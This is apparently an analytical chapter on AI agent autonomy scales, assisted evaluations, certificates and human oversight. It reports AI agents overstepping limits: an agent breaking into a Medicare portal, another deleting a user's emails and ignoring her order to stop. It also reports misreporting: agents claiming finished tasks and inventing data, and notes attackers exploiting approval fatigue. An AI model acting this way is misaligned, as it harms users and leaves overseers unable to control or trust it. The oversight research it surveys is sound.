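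*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) goes furthest in treating autonomy as a capability. It defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task the agent can finish without human help, above a chosen success rate. This is a reasonable measure, similar to METR's time horizon but based on a task's complexity instead of how long it takes humans. But it doesn't capture the difference between the two programmers in Claude Code, because their agents can finish the same tasks.

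An autonomy score can also describe what happened in a single job. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to read the record of a job and score the agent's autonomy by how much the user had to steer it. Essential questions don't lower the score, so the retailer's overnight agent could ask about the refunds in Cardiff and Dundee and still count as highly autonomous. The score combines the effects of the agent's skill, its settings and the user's habits, so a low score doesn't show which of them was responsible.

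### Does the agent know when to hand over?

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the levels for cars, but the step from L2 to L3 depends on the agent's judgment. An agent at L2 handles well-defined parts of a job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that needs a person's help to resume after a pause. An agent at L3 also decides when to return control to a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that can stitch a wound alone but calls the surgeon back if it bleeds unexpectedly.

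In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran around the clock. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted access to a command line, and they could rewrite their own instructions. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they had a great deal of agency. But the paper, which Mirsky co-wrote, places them at L2 because they didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

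The same study contains some evidence that autonomy is not entirely the designer's choice. The software let agents schedule their own work and make progress without a prompt, but they rarely did. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but even after repairs the agents didn't organise their own work this way without explicit instructions.

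An agent's judgment about when to hand over to the user matters most in the middle of Feng and colleagues' scale. A level 3 agent has to know when the user's advice would help, and a level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions. An agent with poor judgment can still run under rules that make it ask before every action or never let it ask.

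Developers can replace some of the judgment with fixed rules in the harness, such as holding every deletion for approval. These rules work for risks somebody has foreseen. They would not have helped with the refunds, because the programmer didn't know that Cardiff and Dundee listed them separately.

### What a single ladder leaves out

Automation researchers were criticising levels of autonomy long before language models could use tools. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out that "autonomy" in everyday use can mean self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do some things autonomously, but a large team of engineers managed them closely because mistakes would have been very costly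 and NASA didn't fully trust the rovers.

Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Their distinction is close to the one Feng and colleagues later drew between capability and autonomy, but Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that designers should stop using levels of autonomy as a guide. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force that had recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating how to define the levels. The task force's main reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and people and computers can divide each one differently.

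The retailer's overnight job has the same problem, because any single level would misdescribe most of it. The programmer reviewed the plan and had the agent keep the old scripts, which makes her a collaborator or a consultant. She was at most an observer during the night, when the agent converted 38 shops. It left her a question about the refunds, as a level 3 agent would, and the live database was off limits throughout.

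Osmani makes a related complaint about ladders for coding agents, and notes that a good day's engineering can involve several levels. He separates how far one agent goes by itself, which he calls agency, from orchestration, which covers how many agents run and who coordinates them. His "agency" is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy. He then combines the two axes in a single stack of six levels. Levels 0 to 3 take one agent from suggestions to pursuing a goal, level 4 adds parallel agents, and level 5 adds a manager agent that assigns the work. A programmer who runs 20 agents and approves their every command has no obvious place in the stack.

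The table shows where five of these scales might place an agent that handles the sales data well but must ask before deleting anything. The placements are interpretations of each scale's wording.

| Scale | What rises with the level | Likely place of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Freedom from user involvement, as designed | Level 4 of 5 |
| The 2023 proposal | The AI's role, from tool to full autonomy | Below level 5, so not an "agent" |
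| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | What the system can do without outside control | A.3 or A.4, depending on the meaning of "can" |
| Mirsky | Independence, including the decision to hand over | L2 if a fixed rule triggers the request, perhaps L3 if the agent decides |
| Osmani | How far one agent goes, then how many run | Level 1 of 5 |

The same approval step puts the agent near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale and near the bottom of Osmani's, so buyers learn little from a vendor's advertisement for a "level 4 agent" unless it names the scale.

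Bradshaw and colleagues regard autonomy as a description of how a machine, its work and its situation interact. A home thermostat works well in a house but not outdoors in Antarctica. Likewise, an agent that can safely answer stock queries alone may need help with refunds, so a developer who chooses one level of autonomy for all its tasks will often choose badly. Feng and colleagues' five roles are still useful for naming the ways a particular task can be divided between user and agent.

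### How an assisted evaluation works

To find out how much help an agent needs, Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user, either a person or another AI, helps the agent when it asks. The testers choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, then proceed as follows:

1. They run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches the threshold, they place it at level 5.
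2. If it fails, they run it again with a user who does what a level 4 user would, such as approving or rejecting actions.
3. They keep increasing the user's involvement, one level per round, until the agent reaches the threshold. The user records every contribution.
4. They assign a level from the record of the successful round, which shows the least involvement at which the agent passed.

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 20 data jobs with a threshold of 80%.

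| Round | The user's part | Jobs passed | The user's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 (55%) | None |
| 2 | Approves actions and supplies passwords | 13 (65%) | 40 minutes |
| 3 | Also answers questions and states preferences | 17 (85%) | 4 hours |

The agent passes in round 3, so it is at level 3. The same results would put it at level 4 with a threshold of 60%, and at level 5 with a threshold of 50%. The small number of jobs adds to the uncertainty, since 17 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

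The test takes 60 runs and four hours and 40 minutes of the user's time. An agent that needed a level 1 user would take 100 runs. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the testers expect the agent to be and moving up or down. Starting at level 3 would save the retailer 20 runs but none of the user's time, because the skipped round has no user. A human helper would also learn the jobs between rounds, so some of the improvement might come from the helper's experience. Using a different person in each round would avoid that but introduce differences between people.

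A deeper problem is that two agents can receive the same level for different reasons. An excellent agent fails round 1 if its harness holds every deletion for approval, because nobody is there to approve. A weaker agent with no approval step can also fail round 1, because it makes mistakes. Both might pass round 2 and receive level 4, one because of its design and the other because of its limited ability. Since Feng and colleagues want to measure autonomy separately from capability, testers would need to repeat round 1 with the approval step switched off. An agent that then passed would have failed the first time because of its design.

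### The nearest thing to a trial

No full trial of the procedure, with rising levels of human help and a final grade, seems to have been published. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It tests the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of involvement from a simulated user. The benchmark has 397 tasks, and the paper compares three settings on the coding and research tasks, where the agent has enough information at the start to attempt the work alone. The table gives the share of tasks completed by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

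| Tasks | No user | Equal partnership | User volunteers information at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

At a 60% threshold, GPT-4.1 would need only an equal partner for research but more involvement for coding, although an equal partner would be enough for both at 50%. The required involvement therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the threshold, which supports Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to giving a whole system one level.

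The results also support the view that capability limits the choice of settings. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, completed 1.7% of the coding tasks both alone and with an equal partner. A developer could design it for any of the five roles, but it would be almost useless for this work in the two settings tested. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 26.1% of the coding tasks alone and 52.2% with a partner, but it completed no research tasks in either setting. It usually delivered a research proposal without using much of the user's help, so having that help available made little difference.

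More help from the user sometimes hurt the agent's performance. When the setting changed from equal partnership to one where the user volunteered information, GPT-4.1 completed 27 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 13 it had previously completed. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to interventions that came too early or distracted the agent. An assisted evaluation raises the user's involvement until the agent passes, which makes sense only if involvement generally helps.

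The form of the help also mattered. On tasks with hidden requirements, GPT-4.1 recovered 29% of its earlier failures when the user could only answer clarifying questions, and 17% when the user could only comment on its work. On tasks that needed repeated checking, it recovered 31% with comments and 14% with answers to questions. Because the better kind of help depends on the task, testers can't always rank kinds of help on one scale from less to more.

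GPT-4.1 also played the user in these experiments. On the coding tasks, its success rate as the agent varied by almost 22 percentage points across three simulated users who had the same information and authority but different personalities. An assisted evaluation therefore measures an agent together with its helper, and an agent that passes at level 3 with a patient expert could easily fail with a hurried one. Simulated users make it practical to repeat the test with many personalities, but someone would still need to check that real users behave like them.

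### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party could use such tests to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent operates at that level and no higher. A government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company would then run its own private tests.

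One use of certificates would be to check the mix of autonomy levels before connecting agents from several developers. If all the agents were at level 1, each would wait for instructions from someone else. Agents that were all at level 5 might communicate so little that a person would struggle to steer them or find the cause of an error.

An agent's autonomy level is a poor measure of danger by itself. The calculator agent could hold a level 5 certificate and be harmless, while a level 4 agent might need only one careless approval to do serious damage. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An agent that can earn the same money after a single approval poses much the same risks. To judge the danger, anyone reading a certificate would therefore also need to know which tools and environment it covers.

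Certificates would also be hard to keep up to date. A new tool or environment can change how an agent involves its user, so the developer would have to renew the certificate, although Feng and colleagues expect minor updates to go through faster. Users of a product like Claude Code can also switch on auto-approval, so the issuer would have to certify either the highest setting a user can reach or each setting separately. An approval step in the harness would be fairly easy to check, since the tester could confirm that the code blocks the action. It would be much harder to guarantee that a model asks for advice when it should, because tests can cover only some of those situations.

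### One system at several settings

Companies already choose how much autonomy to allow their agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, grades agents on two five-level scales, one for what a system is technically capable of and one for what the company allows it to do. The capability grade is the highest level the company can allow, and reviewers lower the allowed level from there until they consider the risk acceptable.

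One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. The reviewers rated its capability at level 4, meaning it can plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal. It runs at an allowed level of 3, where a person supervises it and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues also consider level 2 viable, where the system would only recommend repairs and people would carry them out.

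A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its capability is level 3, but the company allows it only to give advice. The engineers can't easily check its conclusions against an independent source, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

These cases fit Feng and colleagues' thesis well, but they are weak evidence for it because the company devised the scales and graded its own systems, and Zheng and colleagues give no figures comparing results at different allowed levels. Zheng and colleagues also criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no way to decide which level suits an agent's abilities and the consequences of its mistakes.

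Capability limits autonomy for a given kind of work, but a developer can often raise the limit by narrowing the work. On ExxonMobil's scale, a system that only returns results when called has the lowest capability and may run only at the lowest allowed level. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is little more capable, yet it can safely run all day without supervision because it only does sums. Zheng and colleagues allow for this elsewhere, writing that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope.

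Sometimes an agent's customers, rather than its designers, choose how autonomous it is. Anthropic sets Claude Code's defaults, but a programmer decides whether to keep approving commands. At ExxonMobil, the company's risk reviewers decide. A vendor that describes its agent as autonomous may therefore be describing a setting that most customers never use.

An agent may be able to do more alone than people let it do. Anthropic calls this gap a deployment overhang, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. Zheng and colleagues call the gap in their data system a deliberate choice. Bradshaw and colleagues would call that gap under-reliance if the system were competent enough to make the repairs alone.

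## Should a person stay involved when the agent could go on alone?

ExxonMobil has a person approve the repairs its drilling-data system makes, even though the company rates the system as able to do the work alone. That person's time costs money, so the company needs a reason to keep them involved. People who object to treating less human involvement as the goal usually cite the danger of mistakes, the lack of anyone to answer for them, or the quality of the work. Each of these reasons is strong for some jobs and weak for others.

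### Risk and the control people cede

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user gives an agent, the more risks it poses to people. They rank systems on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between paths the programmer has laid out. At the third, it chooses which tool to call, and at the fourth, whether to take another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The developer fixes less in advance at each higher level, so the system can do more that nobody planned for.

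Mitchell and colleagues then drew up a list of 14 values from product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. Accuracy gets harder to protect, because an error that would spoil one sentence in a chat can make an agent choose the wrong tool and then build on the result. Security suffers because an agent needs access to be useful, and one that can pay for its user's shopping can also empty her bank account. Actions that are safe separately can also do harm together. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy makes agents more helpful and sometimes more efficient, but they find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

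One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on how agents work. They didn't count accidents at each level, so they can't say how quickly risk rises or whether it rises for every kind of job. Their definition of full autonomy also changes within the paper. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their table of levels omits the constraints, so by the table Codex is fully autonomous even if a programmer approves every command. Under the definition in the text, the retailer's overnight coding agent isn't fully autonomous, provided the harness confines it to a copy of the code and keeps it out of the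 live database. That definition makes more sense, and it gives no reason to object to letting an agent run all night within firm limits.

In a bounded setting, the danger depends more on what the agent can reach than on whether anyone is watching. A user has no reason to watch the calculator agent do sums all day. Reversible actions are also safer to leave to an agent. A programmer can discard a separate branch where the agent broke an import script, but she can't recall an email it sent to 3,000 customers. Even a reversible mistake can become permanent if nobody notices it before the backup expires.

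Human control can add risk when the person is worse at the task than the machine. If a car drives more safely than its passenger would, she makes a crash more likely by grabbing the wheel. The people who stopped the 1980 alarm had other warning systems to consult and time to compare them. If they had been given only the faulty computer's report and an "approve" button, they might have approved it.

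### Who answers for a decision?

Willison objects to treating agents as replacement staff because they can't answer for their actions. He writes that putting one on a performance improvement plan makes no sense, and he cites the rule on a 1979 IBM training slide that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

That rule would still leave agents plenty to do. Writing off £40,000 of the retailer's sales would be a management decision, but choosing which log to open hardly is. Companies already hold people responsible for work that nobody watches, such as a payroll run.

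One remedy is to name a person who answers for each agent, but that person may be responsible for actions they have no way of discovering. Suppose the finance manager answers for the agent that checks the monthly sales report. She reads that it found the Leeds duplicate and deleted the extra rows. If the deletion turns out to be wrong, the company knows whom to ask, and she can explain why she gave the agent write access. But if the agent also opened the payroll files while looking for the cause, its message may not mention this.

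Making a named person responsible for an agent's work solves only part of the problem if she sees only the result. She has to explain and repair any damage, and knowing this may make her more careful about what the agent can access. To prevent damage during the run, she would also need a record of the agent's actions and the authority to stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that anyone who oversees an agent should have the expertise to judge its output and shouldn't benefit from approving it. A finance manager whose bonus depends on closing the accounts early would have the expertise, but she would also benefit from approving the agent's work.

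### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents went beyond its assignment, which was to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

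OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. But the agent did read parts of the portal's internal files and create a small test file on the server. The dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
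| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A named owner who read only the agent's findings on medical spending might well have missed it, so naming one would probably have done little to shorten the first 54 days. An owner could have made more difference during the next 29 days, after the security team had documented the breach but before anyone told the agency, because OpenAI then needed someone whose job was to report it.

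In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of it, and it has promised money for Australia's cyber defences. But this accountability came after the harm and did nothing to limit it.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is not evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. But it does show how long an unauthorised action can go unreported, even at a company with its own security team and records of the run.

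Closer monitoring can catch problems that tests miss. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, describes another OpenAI model, which staff used for long, open-ended tasks such as mathematics. During a limited, monitored rollout, the model took actions that users hadn't authorised and that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, investigated and added new tests. The company said that the persistence that made the model useful on long tasks also gave it more opportunities to overstep.

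### Agents, people and the two together

It is easier to test whether a person improves the work than to test risk or accountability. An ideal experiment would randomly assign the same jobs to people alone, agents alone and people with agents, then compare the accepted results and the human time spent. Each of the larger experiments from 2025 and 2026 leaves out part of this design.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues tested how long it takes to reproduce a published result by running the original researchers' code. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person did five papers by hand and five with Codex running GPT-5.4, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours each. A random draw decided who worked on which paper and with which method. The agent ran without approvals, but it was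 instructed to ask for help after two or three failed attempts to solve a problem.

Manual sessions took 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit, so the true difference is probably larger. All 25 sessions with the agent finished in time, and in 19 of them the person did nothing after starting the agent. In one of the other six, the agent spent a long time on the wrong approach, then stopped and suggested another, which worked once the person approved it.

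People working alone finished 20 of 25 sessions. People and the agent together finished all 25, and the agent needed no help in at least 19 of them. The study had no agent-only group, so some of the six sessions with human help might have succeeded without it. It also didn't check whether the results were correct, and all five participants were among its authors.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave each of 16 tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo, to three freelancers and four agents. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', but on tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

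Wang and colleagues also report that freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower because they had to check and debug its work. This seems to support keeping a person closely involved, but the sample was small. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI, and in a quarter of those the freelancer handed over the whole task. If these shares refer to the 48 recorded workflows, the slowdown comes from about three. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, so the slowdown may partly reflect less skilled freelancers being more likely to hand over everything.

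The study's only test of an agent working with a person was one demonstration. The Manus agent had failed a data task because it couldn't find the right files. After a person found them, it finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person alone. This shows that a little help can turn a failed run into a successful one, but one task can't give a reliable figure for the time saved. Newer agents would also find more of the files themselves.

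*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 2,234 people were randomly assigned to work with either another person or an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 advertisements. Independent raters scored the ads, and some then ran on the social network X and received about five million views. Teams with an agent produced 50% more ads per person and better text, while teams of two people produced better images. Ads by teams with an agent were also more alike, which could be a drawback for a company running hundreds of them. No agent worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the people in those teams improved the ads.

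| Study | People alone | Agents alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadgir and colleagues, reproducing research | 20 of 25 sessions finished | Not tested separately | 25 of 25 finished, in about half the time |
| Wang and colleagues, office tasks | Higher success rate | Lower success rate, 88.3% less time | One demonstration, 68.7% faster than the person |
| Ju, making advertisements | Better images (pairs of people) | Not tested | 50% more ads per person, better text |

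### When the AI did better alone

The clearest evidence that a person can make results worse predates today's agents. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and do better when creating content. The pair usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better than the person, but usually beat both if the person was better.

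*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Working together, they got four fewer decisions right per 100 than the AI did alone, so the person must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. She would have improved the result only if she could tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

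Most of these experiments asked for a single judgement, whereas an agent may make hundreds of choices in one run. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no overall gain or loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. The finding still weakens the assumption that adding a person can only help. It also fits the HAS-Bench results, in which a more active simulated user sometimes made the agent fail.

Adding collaborators can also lower performance if nothing coordinates them. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports this result from 1,482 sessions in which AI models played the people. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when participants shared notes and a particular participant had to approve certain actions. Real people may forget the notes or disagree with the approval rule, so these results are better for suggesting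 designs than for predicting how well an office would work.

### Scoring collaboration

If people usually work with an agent, testing it alone measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues this and cites a 2024 study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of research with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. It also points out that Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude already measure collaboration, though not quite explicitly. The length of the longest successful task in a real session depends on the user, who picked a suitable task, corrected the agent and perhaps did part of the work.

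Nadgir and colleagues treat a person's gain from working with an agent as a measure separate from accuracy, cost and reliability. After the researchers corrected errors in the original benchmark, several agents scored above 97% on it, so accuracy could hardly distinguish between them. A company choosing an agent could still ask which one saved its staff more time.

These scores also depend on the user's skill. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) concludes from a data-science competition that people who direct the work while AI does the routine parts outperform people or AI working alone. But the winning competitors may have done well because they were good data scientists. Separating their skill from the agent's contribution would require testing the same people with different agents.

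### Approving without reading

Advocates of human involvement often recommend that a person approve each important action, but this works only if she reads what she approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity consider this "approval fatigue" a core vulnerability. Attackers could also exploit it, for instance by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

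Many approval prompts would be hard to judge even for a fresh reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, a person had approved a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

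*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval directly by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

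One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action (34 people) | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
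| Sees only flagged actions (44 people) | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Sets rules in advance (35 people) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setup |

Even people who saw every action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Those who saw fewer prompts spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but didn't block more. The third group did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

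The results look somewhat worse than they are, because the study counted any action the task didn't require as excessive, even if the person was happy with it. Nearly 90% of the group that saw every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly seems a failure of supervision. About 35% let it delete the timesheet, which is more worrying. No real money or files were at stake, and Yan added some people to the third group later without random assignment. The sessions also took only about 11 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how people respond after hundreds of prompts in a week.

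### Supervision by exception

A person could instead step in only when something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users already seem to work roughly this way, approving more in advance and interrupting more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer about every risky action can be less safe than asking about only some, because each question uses up part of the reviewer's limited attention.

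This can be put as a simple calculation. Let *r* be the share of harmful actions that a filter passes to the reviewer, *c* the share of these she catches when she sees only a few prompts, and *d* the share she would catch if she saw them all. Supervision by exception catches more harm if

*r* × *c* > *d*

Suppose the retailer's agent attempts 200 actions in a week, ten of them harmful. If the manager has to review all 200, she catches 40% of the harmful ones, or four. If a filter shows her only 30 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, she can concentrate better and catch 90% of those eight, or about seven. But if the filter picks out only four of the ten, she catches fewer than four, and reviewing all 200 would have been slightly better.

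The filter in Yan's experiment flagged all seven excessive actions, but it gave no advantage because people with ten prompts were no more alert than people with 18. Real filters also miss things. Yan separately tested a model that sorted tools by what they could do, and it would have let through 14% of the tools that a rule was supposed to block.

Agents are often poor judges of when to call for help. In a review of agents in six fields, Rathnayake (2026) found that they often do a task competently but struggle to tell when to pause or involve a person. After each task, Nadgir and colleagues asked several versions of GPT-5 how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If such an agent called a person whenever its confidence fell below 50%, that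 person would get many unnecessary calls and still miss many errors.

Supervision by exception also needs three things from the system around the agent:

- **Visibility.** The supervisor has to see what the agent did, because its own account may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's log could describe extracting data from receipts while the agent was making the data up. An alarm for forbidden actions won't catch everything either, since an agent can stay within its permissions and still do far more than the task required.
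- **Time to act.** An alert is useless if the action is already complete. Yan describes a researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, only for it to start deleting messages from her real inbox and ignore her order to stop. A harness that holds deletions for ten minutes would have given her a chance, whereas an instruction in the prompt depends on the model's obedience.
- **A way to undo the action.** If the retailer keeps deleted rows for a month, the finance manager can correct a mistake she discovers next week. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, so that people can save their attention for those that aren't. Some harm has no undo button at all, and nobody could make the Medicare agent unread the files it had opened.

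If any of these is missing, it is safer to require approval before the agent acts, even if the reviewer makes mistakes. She may approve a wrong deletion one time in three, but without the approval request nobody would stop any of them.

Companies can also measure how closely a supervisor pays attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors find them, moving supervisors between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI so they keep the skill to judge the agent's output. If the finance manager misses three planted errors out of four, the retailer knows it can put little trust in her approval. Planted errors take time to prepare, though, and somebody has to make sure they never reach the real accounts.

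### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

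Other leaders disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said the report confused the question of whether AI should govern society with whether it should complete a particular task from beginning to end. Axios stood by its reporting.

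*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) gives driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as Amodei's examples of tasks. Amodei thinks more automation is clearly desirable in many such cases, but not all. He would slow or stop some of it to limit job losses, and he wants people to supervise AI that helps build the next generation of AI. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about that, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

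The two sides are probably closer than the headlines suggested. Both sell agents that do long tasks alone, and both say that people should govern. Both also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, particularly Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the week before.

Amodei's distinction is useful for unattended work because letting an agent program overnight doesn't give it any say over how society is run, so objections to government by AI don't apply. But the distinction doesn't show that a task is safe to leave unattended. The Medicare agent was only completing a research task and had no governing role.

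Many small tasks can also add up to something like governing. The retailer's agent is completing a task when it reorders stock for one shop. But agents would be running the company if they had set prices, budgets and working hours in all 40 shops for several years and no one on the staff could still explain or change their decisions, even though someone had reasonably handed over each task separately.
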